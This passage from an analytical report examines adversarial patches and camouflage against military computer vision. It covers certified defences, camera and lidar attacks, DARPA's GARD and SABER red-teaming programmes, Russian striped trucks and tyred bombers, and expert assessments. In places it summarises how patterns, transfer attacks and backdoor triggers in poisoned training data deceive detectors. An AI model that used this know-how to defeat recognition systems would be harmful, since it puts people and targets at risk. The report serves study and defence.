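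Even an established certificate normally applies only to a test image whose clean version the developers have, and a drone's computer has no clean version of the picture it receives. It could run the same check on the incoming picture, but a successful patch would make the check fail. In the truck example, the program labels the patched picture "car" and the same picture with mask B "truck", so it can recover the right answer but can't certify it.

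Zhou and colleagues address this with up to four masks at a time. If one mask produces an answer that stays the same wherever three more masks go, their program certifies that answer, on the assumption that the picture contains at most one patch of the stated size. They attacked 500 ImageNet photographs and compared their method with PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser:

| Patch | Correct, no defence | Correct, PatchCURE | Correct, Zhou and colleagues | Certified by Zhou and colleagues, where the patch had worked |
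|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of picture | 14.6% | 67.6% | 62.4% | 35.1% |
| 2% of picture | 0.0% | 62.2% | 49.0% | 24.8% |

PatchCURE recovered more correct labels, but it could not certify any of the images on which the patch had worked. The newer method gives up some accuracy to identify answers that the patch cannot have changed. A certified answer can still be wrong if the classifier would make the same mistake without the patch, such as labelling a bus as a truck.

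Other methods guarantee an alarm rather than a correct label, which is an easier guarantee to make. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), the HiCert method certified 70.1% of ImageNet images on one network and 73.6% on another against a patch covering 2% of the image. The best older methods in the comparison reached 64.9% and 57.8%. But Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can deliberately set off such an alarm every time. If a weapon held its fire whenever the alarm sounded, a patch would protect a truck just by triggering the alarm.

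All these methods give one label to each picture. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to pictures with several labels, while ObjectSeeker protects detectors against hiding attacks. For each of many horizontal and vertical lines across the picture, ObjectSeeker blanks out one side at a time and runs the detector on the other. If the patch lies entirely on the blank side, it can't affect that result. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that ObjectSeeker lowers performance on pictures without patches by about 1% and achieves certified results two to six times as high as those of earlier methods.

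A patch on the truck is harder to deal with than one beside it, because the blank area may also cover much of the truck. ObjectSeeker's running time grows exponentially with the number of patches, according to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. ObjectSeeker's certificate covers only hiding attacks, so an attacker could still try to make the detector report a truck on an empty field.

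### Combining frames, scales and sensors

A system can also reduce a pattern's effect without changing the model, for example by combining frames. However, a rule for combining frames that makes hiding attacks harder tends to make appearing attacks easier, as in the production cars that stored signs.

Shrinking the picture, as RAND recommended, or processing it at several sizes may help because many patterns work only at some scales. An attacker can respond by designing a pattern to work on average across many sizes. Athalye and colleagues defeated the random-resizing defence this way, but they could change every pixel. A pattern on a truck's roof covers far less of the picture, and the coarse shapes that survive shrinking may not work close up.

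Adding another sensor seems more promising, since a printed colour pattern has no direct effect on radar or on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The benefit depends on how the software combines the results. If the software reports a vehicle when either sensor finds one, an attacker has to deceive both to hide it, but if both sensors must agree, deceiving the camera is enough.

One object can deceive two sensors at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) computed shapes for objects such as traffic cones so that open-source driving software would fail to detect them. Changing an object's shape alters both the returning laser pulses and the shading in the camera image. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time across different objects and programs that combine camera and lidar data. The researchers 3D-printed an object and confirmed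 the effect with a real camera and lidar. In simulation, a car running one of the driving systems hit the object every time. However, the researchers designed the attacks with knowledge of the software, and they did not test the collisions with a real car.

The cone hides only itself, whereas an army would want to hide a vehicle. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) digitally placed the same computer-designed object on the roofs of different cars. It hid many of them from detectors that combined camera and lidar data. Most of the effect came through the camera. In detectors that merge the two kinds of data early, false information from the image can corrupt a correct lidar measurement. The object could also make these detectors report distant vehicles that did not exist. Adversarial training considerably reduced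 the hiding effect but was much less effective against the false vehicles.

Thermal cameras are a more likely second sensor on a small drone. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) shaped a heat-blocking patch to hide a person from both visible-light and infrared detectors. They report success rates of 73.33% against YOLOv3 and 69.17% against Faster R-CNN. They also cut patches from heat-insulating material and tested them with real cameras. The results may not apply to a truck with a hot engine, and none of these experiments involved a military system. But they show that an attacker who can choose an object's shape and material, as well as its colour, may be able to defeat two sensors with one object.

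### What military programmes have produced

In 2019, the US military research agency DARPA announced its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), seeking defences that would work against broad classes of attack rather than only those chosen in advance. DARPA (2019) used the altered stop sign as its example and described it as tricking a self-driving car, although the 2017 researchers had tested only classifiers.

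GARD's clearest public results are the test bed, datasets and software that DARPA released in December 2021 to help researchers evaluate defences (DARPA, 2021). One dataset, APRICOT, contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, so developers can test defences on real prints without making their own.

DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA's GARD programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DARPA's Matt Turek said GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against physical attacks as well as noise patterns. This is the agency's own assessment, and it doesn't show how well any weapon resists a patch. The transfer also doesn't show that any weapon uses the tools.

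The National Academies' chapter, published while GARD was still running, is cautious about both attacks and defences. It concludes that attacks requiring free access to the model are unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems. But it notes that an enemy could compute an attack on a more accessible model and transfer it to the target, or use camouflage, which requires no access to the target. The tests on production cars suggest transfer is possible but unreliable.

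The chapter finds that greater robustness often seems to reduce performance, and that researchers don't understand this trade-off well even on standard test images, which are also inadequate for simulating attacks in operations. The chapter recommends that the Air Force fund research on the trade-off under operational conditions, against both known and novel attacks. It lists certified robustness as a promising area, though past methods were slow and applied only in restrictive cases.

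Much of its other advice concerns computer security, such as authenticating every sensor and user. This could stop an enemy from feeding false images into the system, but it would not stop an authenticated camera from filming a truck painted to deceive the software. The chapter also suggests keeping some models in reserve for a war and using separate monitoring software to take control if an AI system exceeds set limits. According to the chapter, nobody understands well how attacks affect people and AI working together, which matters when an operator checks the software's targets.

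A 2023 US Defense Department directive, quoted by the National Academies, requires evaluators to test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) said that the department lacked suitable tools, a testing ground and guidelines for certifying red teams to attack its AI systems in security tests. Bastian manages GARD's successor, SABER, which aims to build such a team.

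DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes SABER as a 24-month programme. Its red team is to combine physical changes, attacks on AI models, hacking and electronic warfare. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, earlier tests took place under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, so the risks to military systems remain largely unknown.

Bastian's plan contains two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow a driverless ground vehicle equipped with cameras, thermal sensors, lidar and radar. In the other, it tries to make a drone with an ordinary camera, and possibly a thermal one, fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. These exercises could supply evidence that public research still lacks, because they would measure whether an attack changes what a complete system does.

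The main measure is the red team's effectiveness,

R = 1 ÷ (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

where P is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to 1. Suppose the weights are equal and P, T and C are all 0.5. R is then 2. If a better attack cuts the vehicle's speed from a half to a quarter of normal, R rises to 2.4, an improvement of 20%, which is the plan's target for the third of four experiments in each exercise. The team could also raise R by making the same attack faster or cheaper, so a higher score would not necessarily mean that an attack did more damage.

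SABER is a programme for finding weaknesses, so a successful red team would not by itself provide a defence. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the exercises to models that classify or detect things. It excludes newer, language-driven AI, so the exercises would not test drones that might follow instructions on a written sign.

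DARPA awarded BAE Systems a SABER contract worth $3,888,370 on 1 February 2026, according to the official notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that more contracts might follow. If the 24 months began with that award, the programme will run until early 2028. DARPA does not appear to have published results from either exercise by December 2026, and may keep some secret because the plan provides for classified work.

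## Reports from the war in Ukraine

Russian forces have twice covered equipment, apparently to confuse machine vision. In 2023 they laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and in 2026 they painted trucks in bold black and white patterns. Photographs show both measures, but there is far less evidence that either prevented a strike.

### Tyres on parked aircraft

Tyres appeared in about August 2023 on Russian bombers at Engels-2, an air base some 300 miles from Ukraine that Ukrainian drones had attacked many times, and later on other types of aircraft. Some observers thought the tyres gave physical protection against drones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that they were more likely meant to confuse missiles that compare their camera image with stored pictures of targets. Ukraine had recently received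 cruise missiles that use an infrared camera to find their targets in the last stage of flight.

A missile of that kind doesn't necessarily use a trained neural network. It may only compare the outline in front of it with a stored one, and a row of tyres could spoil the match. Rubber also warms and cools at a different rate from metal, so the tyres might alter an infrared image as well as an ordinary one. Photographs can't show which threat the Russians meant the tyres to counter, because they could disrupt a matching system, cause errors in a trained detector and stop some fragments.

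The main support for the machine-vision explanation is a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In the transcript of a CSIS panel, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), Moore says that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone reported this as confirmation of why Russia had used tyres, but in that remark Moore mentioned neither Russia nor missiles and gave no test results.

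Moore and Michael Foster, Central Command's chief data officer, had discussed the Russian bombers more directly a few months earlier, in DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants 'self-service' computer vision for warfighters*. Foster said the "presumed point" of the tyres was to defeat AI, and Moore called them the best example of the problem. Both officials believed that tyres can mislead computer vision, but Foster was guessing at Russia's purpose.

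Russia also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels, most likely as decoys.

### The striped trucks

On 30 May 2026, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express described a KamAZ truck with contrasting stripes, according to UNITED24 Media. Two days later, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) showed KamAZ and Ural trucks in two designs, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and the other with leaf-like swirls. Both designs covered most of the truck, including the wheels.

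The Russians are unlikely to have introduced the swirls after the stripes to stay ahead of Ukrainian software, although the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL suggested they might have. Photographs of both designs emerged within days of each other, which left hardly any time for Ukraine to retrain its software and for Russia to respond. Different units may have tried different designs.

Journalists call the paint "dazzle camouflage", after the geometric patterns that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. Those patterns made it harder for a submarine crew to judge a ship's course and speed through a periscope. Space War's *World Wars camouflage technique could have benefits in modern warfare* (2011) reports Bristol research that found high-contrast patterns on army vehicles change how fast they seem to move, which might protect them from rocket-propelled grenades. A person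 firing a grenade has to aim ahead of a moving vehicle, but a guided drone can correct its course until it hits, so misjudging the speed should matter much less.

Russian sources say the trucks' paint is meant to counter drones. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), reprinted from France 24, quotes a military blogger who called it an attempt to confuse drones' guidance systems. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) says the paint is intended to work against the Hornet, a US-made attack drone.

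No source shows that anyone used a model to compute these patterns. The accounts of the paint mention no surrogate model, no search for an effective design and no trial on a detector. The paint's appearance can't show whether the pattern was computed, but painters would have to reproduce a computed pattern accurately over cabs, wheels and canvas. Newdick describes the paint as a logical but improvised response. Unless better evidence appears, it is best to treat the stripes as unfamiliar paint rather than a computed pattern.

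Computing a pattern for the Hornet would also require a good surrogate for its software. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that Russian specialists have examined the remains of many of these drones. It describes hardware and radio links, but doesn't report that anyone recovered the vision model.

### What the Hornet does and what its operator does

The Hornet is a propeller-driven polystyrene drone with a wingspan of about two metres and a reported price of $6,000. Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes the drone. Ukraine uses it against trucks on roads far behind the front, including some roads that civilians also use.

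In Shumlianskyi's account, the drone can fly along a route by itself, and its software recognises objects in the video and shows the operator what kind of target each one is. The operator decides which to attack, and the drone then locks on and dives without further steering. RFE/RL calls this sequence "choose-and-forget" and notes that it could let one person oversee several drones.

Some experts have suggested that the Hornet can also find and strike targets with no human involvement. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology agency, told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human" and that AI only helps with parts of the process. Both claims could be true, because the drone may be capable of autonomous strikes that its users don't allow. Outsiders have little means of checking. Shumlianskyi mentions cases in which a Hornet switched from its original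 target to infantry, but either the operator or the software could have made the switch.

*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said in September that most Hornet strikes used "AI guidance and targeting". This phrase could cover anything from finding a truck to following one that a person had picked, so it doesn't show in what share of strikes a detector's mistake could have saved the truck.

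The paint would probably affect each stage of an attack differently. A Russian blogger described the stripes as an attempt to confuse the Hornet's guidance system, which uses AI in the last phase of flight. France 24 also quotes a blogger who thought the stripes were unlikely to affect modern algorithms at all. Newdick presumes that they are meant to prevent detection during the search, which is more technically plausible because software that only follows a marked object doesn't need to recognise it as a truck.

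### Why unfamiliar paint might work

The experts who think the stripes could help all give roughly the same reason, which is that the detector may not have been trained on trucks that look like this. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. Forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol of the Russian invasion would be obvious features for it to learn. If its training images include no striped trucks, De Cubber said, the stripes "would certainly have an effect" on its performance. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint pushes the trucks out of distribution, meaning outside the range of examples the detector was trained on.

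De Cubber added that a model trained on military buses should not extend that label to school buses, so developers can't just make the detector less particular. A detector that accepts many unfamiliar vehicles as military trucks may miss fewer striped trucks, but it will probably also mistake more civilian vehicles for military ones.

*Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a notice from Humphreys's own UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, is more definite, saying that experts confirm the patterns can mislead such systems. But it repeats what Humphreys told RFE/RL and adds no test. The experts were reasoning from how detectors generally learn, and none reported running striped trucks through the Hornet's software.

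Their argument makes some loss of accuracy likely but gives no estimate of its size. Ordinary decals had little effect on detectors in the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, but paint that covers a whole truck could have a much larger effect.

According to UNIAN, Ukrainian analysts pointed out that dazzle paint worked against optical rangefinders, and only for large ships at long distances. They concluded that it makes practically no sense against machine vision because algorithms work on other principles. That is a fair objection to the comparison with 1917, but it doesn't answer De Cubber and Humphreys, whose argument is about training images, not judging a ship's course.

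Thermal cameras are a more serious problem for the stripes. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that paint would offer very little protection from a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging. Nick Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, added that the protection depends on how the drone combines its cameras and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature. This objection was weaker for the Hornet, at least in May 2026. Shumlianskyi reports that it carried two daytime cameras and that a thermal camera had been used only experimentally.

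### When a person is watching

Commentators agree that the stripes don't hide a truck from a person. Defense Express expected them to have little effect on a drone operator, except perhaps a psychological one, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which relays a report in The Telegraph. Newdick thinks the paint is useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, even on a screen, because the stripes are much more conspicuous than plain green.

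An invented example shows how much depends on the operator. Suppose the software draws a frame round 70 of 100 ordinary trucks but only 40 of 100 striped ones. The operator watches the same video and spots 30% of the ordinary trucks that the software missed, and 60% of the striped ones, because they stand out. Together they find

ordinary trucks: 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 79

striped trucks: 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76

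The paint has badly damaged the detector's performance but barely protected the trucks. If the operator supervises several drones and looks only at objects the detector has framed, however, the figures are 70 and 40. The stripes would so protect trucks better as operators leave more of the search to software. In July 2026 most combat drones still had a human pilot, according to an Economist article that Infobae published in Spanish.

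### Retraining and repainting

Humphreys expects any one design to work only briefly. Developers would need thousands of images of striped trucks to retrain the model, after which the Russians could change the paint and the developers would have to start again. Moore had described the same problem with the tyres in 2024, saying that if retraining takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. On the same panel, the moderator, Gregory Allen, cited a colleague's view that models for Ukraine have to change every week because Russian tactics do.

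The relative speeds can be put into a rough formula. If one side introduces a new pattern every P days and the other needs U days to update its detectors, the detectors are out of date for

U ÷ P of the time

or all of it if U is larger than P. With a new pattern every 60 days, a six-month update never catches up. Central Command's goal in 2024 was to let its own analysts build new models within seven days, which would reduce the share to about 12%.

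This calculation favours the painters, because it assumes that every truck changes at once. An army has to repaint its trucks one by one, while developers can copy an updated model to many drones. The formula also assumes that each new pattern is as unfamiliar to the model as the first, but a model that has learned stripes and swirls may rely less on colour and more on shape, and so cope better with a third design. Newdick notes that developers can train models quickly in a digital environment, so they needn't always wait for battlefield footage, but thinks it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless series of patterns.

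The stripes could even become a liability. Newdick points out that a drone could be trained to look for them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like that. Most of the computed patches that researchers tested in drone photographs had the same drawback. But Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern may also react to a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

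Brave1 told RFE/RL that the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but declined to give specifics. The Economist reported Brave1's claim that Ukraine was adapting faster. Brave1, an agency that supports the drones, has an interest in saying so and published no figures that would let anyone check the claim.

### What the photographs leave out

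A photograph of an undamaged striped truck shows that somebody painted it, but it is little evidence that the paint works, because drones miss ordinary trucks too. DroneXL (2026) quotes a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, another drone from the Hornet's maker, that advertises a direct-hit rate of over 70%. Even by the seller's figure, up to three in ten attacks may miss when the target is unpainted.

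A fair test would compare how often drones strike striped and unstriped trucks on the same roads in the same period. According to Vesti.bg, the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, nearly all of them before the first striped truck became known, so that figure could serve as a starting point. If a later month also had 130 recorded strikes and 5% of the trucks on the road had stripes, about 6 or 7 strikes should hit striped trucks if the paint had no effect, and about 3 if it halved the risk. But even if the paint had no effect, there would be an 11% chance of seeing 3 or fewer, so one such month couldn't show whether the paint works.

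Nobody has published how many trucks Russia has painted, which models the drones run, how often those models have been retrained or what share of strikes depends on them. Russia should know how many painted trucks it has lost, but can't easily tell which ones a drone passed over without reacting. Ukrainian units may have footage of those passes, but neither side has much reason to share what it knows.

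Any comparison would also have to allow for differences other than the paint. Units that take the trouble to paint their vehicles may also post better lookouts, carry jammers or avoid the worst roads. If their trucks survived more often, the paint might not be the reason.

### Reports since July 2026

Later accounts of how Russia counters the Hornet describe other measures. A Russian drone technician told the state news agency TASS in August that trucks now bring supplies no closer than 40 km from the front. Buggies and vans carry the supplies the next 20 km, and soldiers take them the rest of the way on foot or on quad bikes. In UNIAN's *РФ навчилася протидіяти дронам Hornet*, from October, a Ukrainian officer says that the Russians have partly learned to counter the drone, that enthusiasm for it has cooled, and that there are problems with the Starlink satellite link. In late November the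 Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty relayed a defence ministry account in which a gunner credited jamming and small arms, and said a shotgun sometimes worked best.

None of the three accounts mentions paint. This is weak evidence that the stripes didn't make a big difference, since soldiers listing what works would probably include a cheap measure that had saved many trucks. But they might also keep quiet about a measure that still worked.

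The Economist reported in July that some Russian drones now also carry dazzle patterns, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. As of early December 2026, no published account appears to show another country's army copying the striped trucks.

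## Expert assessments of the threat to autonomous weapons

Analysts assessing the threat to weapons mostly reason from experiments, because reports from Ukraine don't establish whether a deceptive pattern has ever protected a truck from attack. They disagree, partly because they have different attacks in mind, such as hiding a missile launcher from a distant aircraft or making a sentry gun fire at shoppers.

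### What an adversary could gain

Jonathan Kwik, who studies international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, lists six aims an attacker might have in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). The table shows the kind of attack each aim requires and the closest experimental result.

| Aim | Attack needed | Closest experimental result |
|---|---|---|
| Hide forces | Hiding attack | Printed patches hid people at close range, but patches on a Jeep had no effect above about 30 m |
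| Make forces look protected | Targeted attack | Patterned spectacles let the wearer pass for someone else |
| Cause friendly fire | Tampering with the training data | A tampered classifier misread handwritten digits |
| Turn fire on civilians | Targeted attack | A classifier labelled a toy turtle "rifle" in 82% of photographs |
| Fake the presence of civilians | Appearing attack, many times over | Stickers on a wall made a detector report stop signs |
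| Destroy trust in the system | Untargeted attack | Most successful attacks on classifiers and detectors |

Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, explains why some of these aims are harder than others. A pattern that hides a soldier only has to stop the software from reporting a soldier, whereas one that makes the soldier look like a member of the Red Cross has to produce that particular label, which the weapon's software may not have. For instance, the ShapeShifter stop sign designed to be detected as a person stopped the detector from reporting a stop sign in nearly every frame, but made it report a person in fewer than half.

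Stickers are least useful for causing friendly fire, because an army can't put them on its enemy's tanks. Kwik's example of friendly fire relies on poisoning, which means tampering with the training data so that the model learns a mistake. In a more refined version, called a backdoor, the model works normally until it encounters a trigger. Kwik cites an experiment in which a digit classifier labeled images "8" whenever one corner pixel had a certain value. The trigger matters because without one the enemy would soon notice its weapons destroying each other. An attacker must influence the training data to poison a model, but may be able to do so just by leaving altered pictures on the internet for developers to collect.

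To illustrate the fourth aim, Kwik imagines an army that hands out toy turtles at a market in a town its enemy occupies. The occupier's sentry guns mistake the toys for rifles and kill dozens of villagers, and public outrage forces the occupier to withdraw the guns. Kwik writes that this could happen today. The turtle experiment only weakly supports that claim, because it was a white-box attack on a classifier, not on a detector searching a street. In images from the small drone camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulated, a 15 cm toy 50 metres away would be about two pixels wide. A sentry gun's camera may have a much longer lens, but the attacker would still need a good copy of the gun's model.

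A less demanding version of this aim is to make the weapon fire at anything except the real target. Kwik compares it to the false intelligence Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Any false target will do, so an appearing attack is enough. In the road-sign tests, appearing attacks succeeded over a whole approach more often than hiding attacks.

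Faking the presence of civilians only works against a weapon that holds its fire when it detects too many of them. The attacker would have to make the software report dozens of people who aren't there. Researchers have made detectors report nonexistent stop signs and vehicles, but none of the experiments described here produced a false crowd.

Almost any kind of error can damage trust in a weapon, but only if somebody notices it. An army that keeps deceiving a weapon to discredit it may lose the ability to hide from it, because hiding works best when nobody notices the deception.

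### Why some analysts are worried

The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 report by Marcus Comiter, argues that these weaknesses come from how models learn and can't currently be fixed the way a software bug can. An attacker can alter objects in more ways than any set of training pictures can cover.

Comiter gives several reasons why armies are especially exposed. They routinely lose equipment in battle, and many of their models have to run on the equipment itself because battlefield networks can't carry enough data to a distant computer. An enemy who recovers a drone may therefore recover its model. Military images are also expensive to collect and label, so different branches will want to share them and may pay non-experts or outside companies to do the labelling. That gives spies more places to steal the data or tamper with it. Comiter also expects an enemy with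 a working attack to save it for a critical moment, so the defender might see no sign of trouble before then.

Comiter's report opens with a much weaker example, in which a terrorist uses tape to make self-driving cars see a stop sign as a green light. The 2017 experiment did not show this. Kwik repeats the example and also writes that Tencent used a roadside television to set off the wipers of passing Teslas, although Tesla said the television had stood directly in front of the windscreen. Comiter's points about captured equipment and shared data don't depend on either example.

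*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, shows how easy it can be to compute an attack. A common classifier labelled a photograph of a university building "castle" with 85.8% confidence. After changes to the photograph that a person would hardly notice, the classifier labelled it "triceratops" with 99.9% confidence. The attack took at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

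Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier, and compares this to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against similar drones. But the attack altered an image file, so it is little evidence of whether such camouflage would still work once it was printed, viewed from a distance and exposed to weather. Lohn acknowledges that getting an altered input to the victim's system is harder in some cases than in others.

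Lohn also thinks that defenders are losing, because retraining a model takes more resources than finding a new attack. The report therefore recommends designing the whole system to withstand one model's failure, with redundant parts and, where possible, people who can intervene.

Two years later, Lohn and other RAND researchers concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US forces than academic research implies. The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier one is mainly about how easily an attacker can compute a misleading input, while the RAND researchers studied whether an army could use one in the field.

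Official bodies have expressed concern too. Kwik cites documents from the US Defense Department, NATO and the French defence ministry. Kwik also lists China, but the source is an American account of Chinese thinking, a 2023 paper from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. The American research organisation CNA (2020) called vulnerability to adversarial attack a major unsolved challenge. These documents show that military institutions take the problem seriously, but not how often an attack would work.

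### One flaw in many weapons

If an army gives thousands of drones the same vision model, a pattern that deceives one may deceive them all. In a 2015 assessment cited by Kwik, the US Defense Department compared this to monoculture, growing a single crop that one disease can wipe out, and warned that "one or a small number of weaknesses" could endanger much of the force.

Suppose an enemy's trucks carry a pattern with a 20% chance of working against any given model, and 100 drones search for the trucks. The table compares a fleet that uses one model with a fleet split equally among five unrelated models.

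| | One model | Five unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of drones deceived | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that all 100 are deceived | 20% | 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000 |
| Chance that at least some are deceived | 20% | 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67% |

Using several models makes a small failure more likely and a total failure very unlikely, but it doesn't reduce the average number of failures. This is usually better for an army that can keep fighting after losing some of its drones but not after losing all of them at once.

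Real models are usually related. Developers often start from the same public models, and Comiter expects military branches to share training images, so one pattern may deceive several of the five models. Training separate models can also make each one weaker, as RAND found when it divided one set of images among three models.

However, drones running the same software won't necessarily fail together. Those that approach a truck from different heights and angles receive different pictures, and a pattern that deceives the model from directly above may fail from the side. The argument that they would fail together is strongest for a backdoor, because its designer can choose a trigger that works under many conditions. Sharing a model also makes repair easier, since a single update can fix every drone.

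### Knowledge, cost and repair

Sceptics argue that an enemy seldom knows enough about the model to compute a good pattern, that simpler deception is cheaper, and that developers can update a model once they notice the trick. Zhang and colleagues at RAND make all three arguments, but for a hypothetical aircraft at 25,000 feet watching from about 250 km away, roughly 600 times the distance in their own experiment with the Jeep. They also studied only attempts to hide, so their results have little bearing on aims that require a false target or a false label.

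The first assumption holds less well for cheap drones, because they fly much closer to their targets. But they often get close only in the final dive, after the software has found the target. Drones that search from low altitude are more exposed to deceptive patches, as are ground robots and sentry guns, which may first detect a person at short range.

Captured drones could give an enemy the knowledge it lacks, as Comiter and Lohn warned. But capturing the hardware doesn't necessarily give the enemy the model, and there is no published account of Russia recovering the Hornet's model.

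Having a copy of the target's model may not be enough to deceive it. RAND's patches failed at height even though the team had full knowledge of its detectors. Most of the patterns tested on production cars failed even at close range, probably because they did not transfer from the models they were designed for to the ones in the cars. An attacker therefore needs both a good copy of the model and a camera that comes close enough. Captured low-flying drones make that combination more likely than in RAND's scenario, but nobody appears to have published a test of it on a military drone.

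The argument about cost is stronger. Comiter explains how pattern recognition fails with the example of the inflatable tanks that the Allies used in the Second World War to make Germany expect an invasion at Calais. The tanks deceived human analysts and would probably deceive many detectors too. A computed pattern deceives only the software, so an army that can afford only one kind of deception should usually choose the kind that works on both people and software. Patterns are more attractive where ordinary concealment is impractical, such as on aircraft that are hard to cover with nets or trucks that have to keep moving.

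The expense is mainly in the knowledge and computation needed to design a pattern. Once a team has one that works, printing or painting it need not cost much more than any other design. Kwik argues that this favours poorer armies and insurgents, who can attack expensive AI weapons without owning any.

Zhang and colleagues compare the problem of countering these attacks to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar, and the faster side gained the advantage. They estimate that developers would need days to weeks to prepare a countermeasure and only hours to install new software, though training people to work differently would take weeks. They say updating a model against one known pattern is often trivial, so an attack "can only be used once" if the defender discovers it.

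This is consistent with Lohn's view, which was about the whole contest between attackers and defenders. Teaching a model to recognise one pattern is much easier than protecting it from every pattern an enemy might compute next.

The estimate also leaves open how long discovery takes. Zhang and colleagues call that highly variable and partly a matter of luck, because a hiding attack is meant to go unnoticed. Suppose a detector normally finds 70% of trucks, and 5% of the trucks carry a pattern that lowers their chance of detection to 20%. The overall rate is then

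0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 20% = 67.5%

Developers could easily attribute a fall of 2.5 percentage points to the weather. Bold stripes are easy to notice, and photographs of the Russian trucks were public within days, but a subtle pattern on a few important vehicles might go unnoticed for much longer. An army that expects to use a pattern only once has good reason to save it, as Comiter predicted. An attack on many identical weapons at the right moment could matter even if developers fixed the flaw a week later.

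More recent work repeats the sceptical argument but adds little evidence. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) warns that academic attacks may fail in real situations, but it cites the RAND study in support, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds that hacking a system's AI is often more practical, provided the attacker already has access. The National Academies likewise call strong cyber defence the first protection against many, and probably most, attacks on AI, though it cannot prevent physical alterations such as painting a truck.

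### Mistakes without an attacker

Target recognition can fail badly even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a test that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force disclosed in December 2021. An experimental program had worked well with data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above.

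According to Simpson, the program was right only about 25% of the time but was 90% confident in its answers. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the account doesn't show which change caused the errors. Simpson said the program failed because it had been trained on the wrong data.

Developers of driverless cars can film more streets to fill gaps in their training data. This is harder for military developers, who may have many pictures of a missile launcher from above but very few from the side. They can generate artificial pictures, but these may not match what a sensor records in battle.

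Machine vision failures can also be fatal outside war. CNA describes a 2016 crash in which a Tesla driver died after Autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. It attributes the failure to training data that did not include such a scene.

These cases partly support the worried analysts. An enemy may not need to know the model if an unusual angle or coat of paint is enough to confuse it. But an army that relies on this can't predict the result. It might hide its truck, or it might make the software confidently identify another object as a truck.

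High confidence in wrong answers also weakens a common safeguard. A developer might program a weapon to ignore any target identified with less than 80% confidence. That rule would protect an unfamiliar truck that scored lower. But if most of the Air Force program's errors had scores near 90%, the rule would have stopped few of them.

Frequent ordinary errors also make it harder to recognise the ones an enemy has caused. If a detector starts making more errors than usual, its developers have to find out whether the cause is fog, a new type of vehicle or an enemy pattern. This could delay a repair that the sceptics expect to be quick.

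### What an operator would notice

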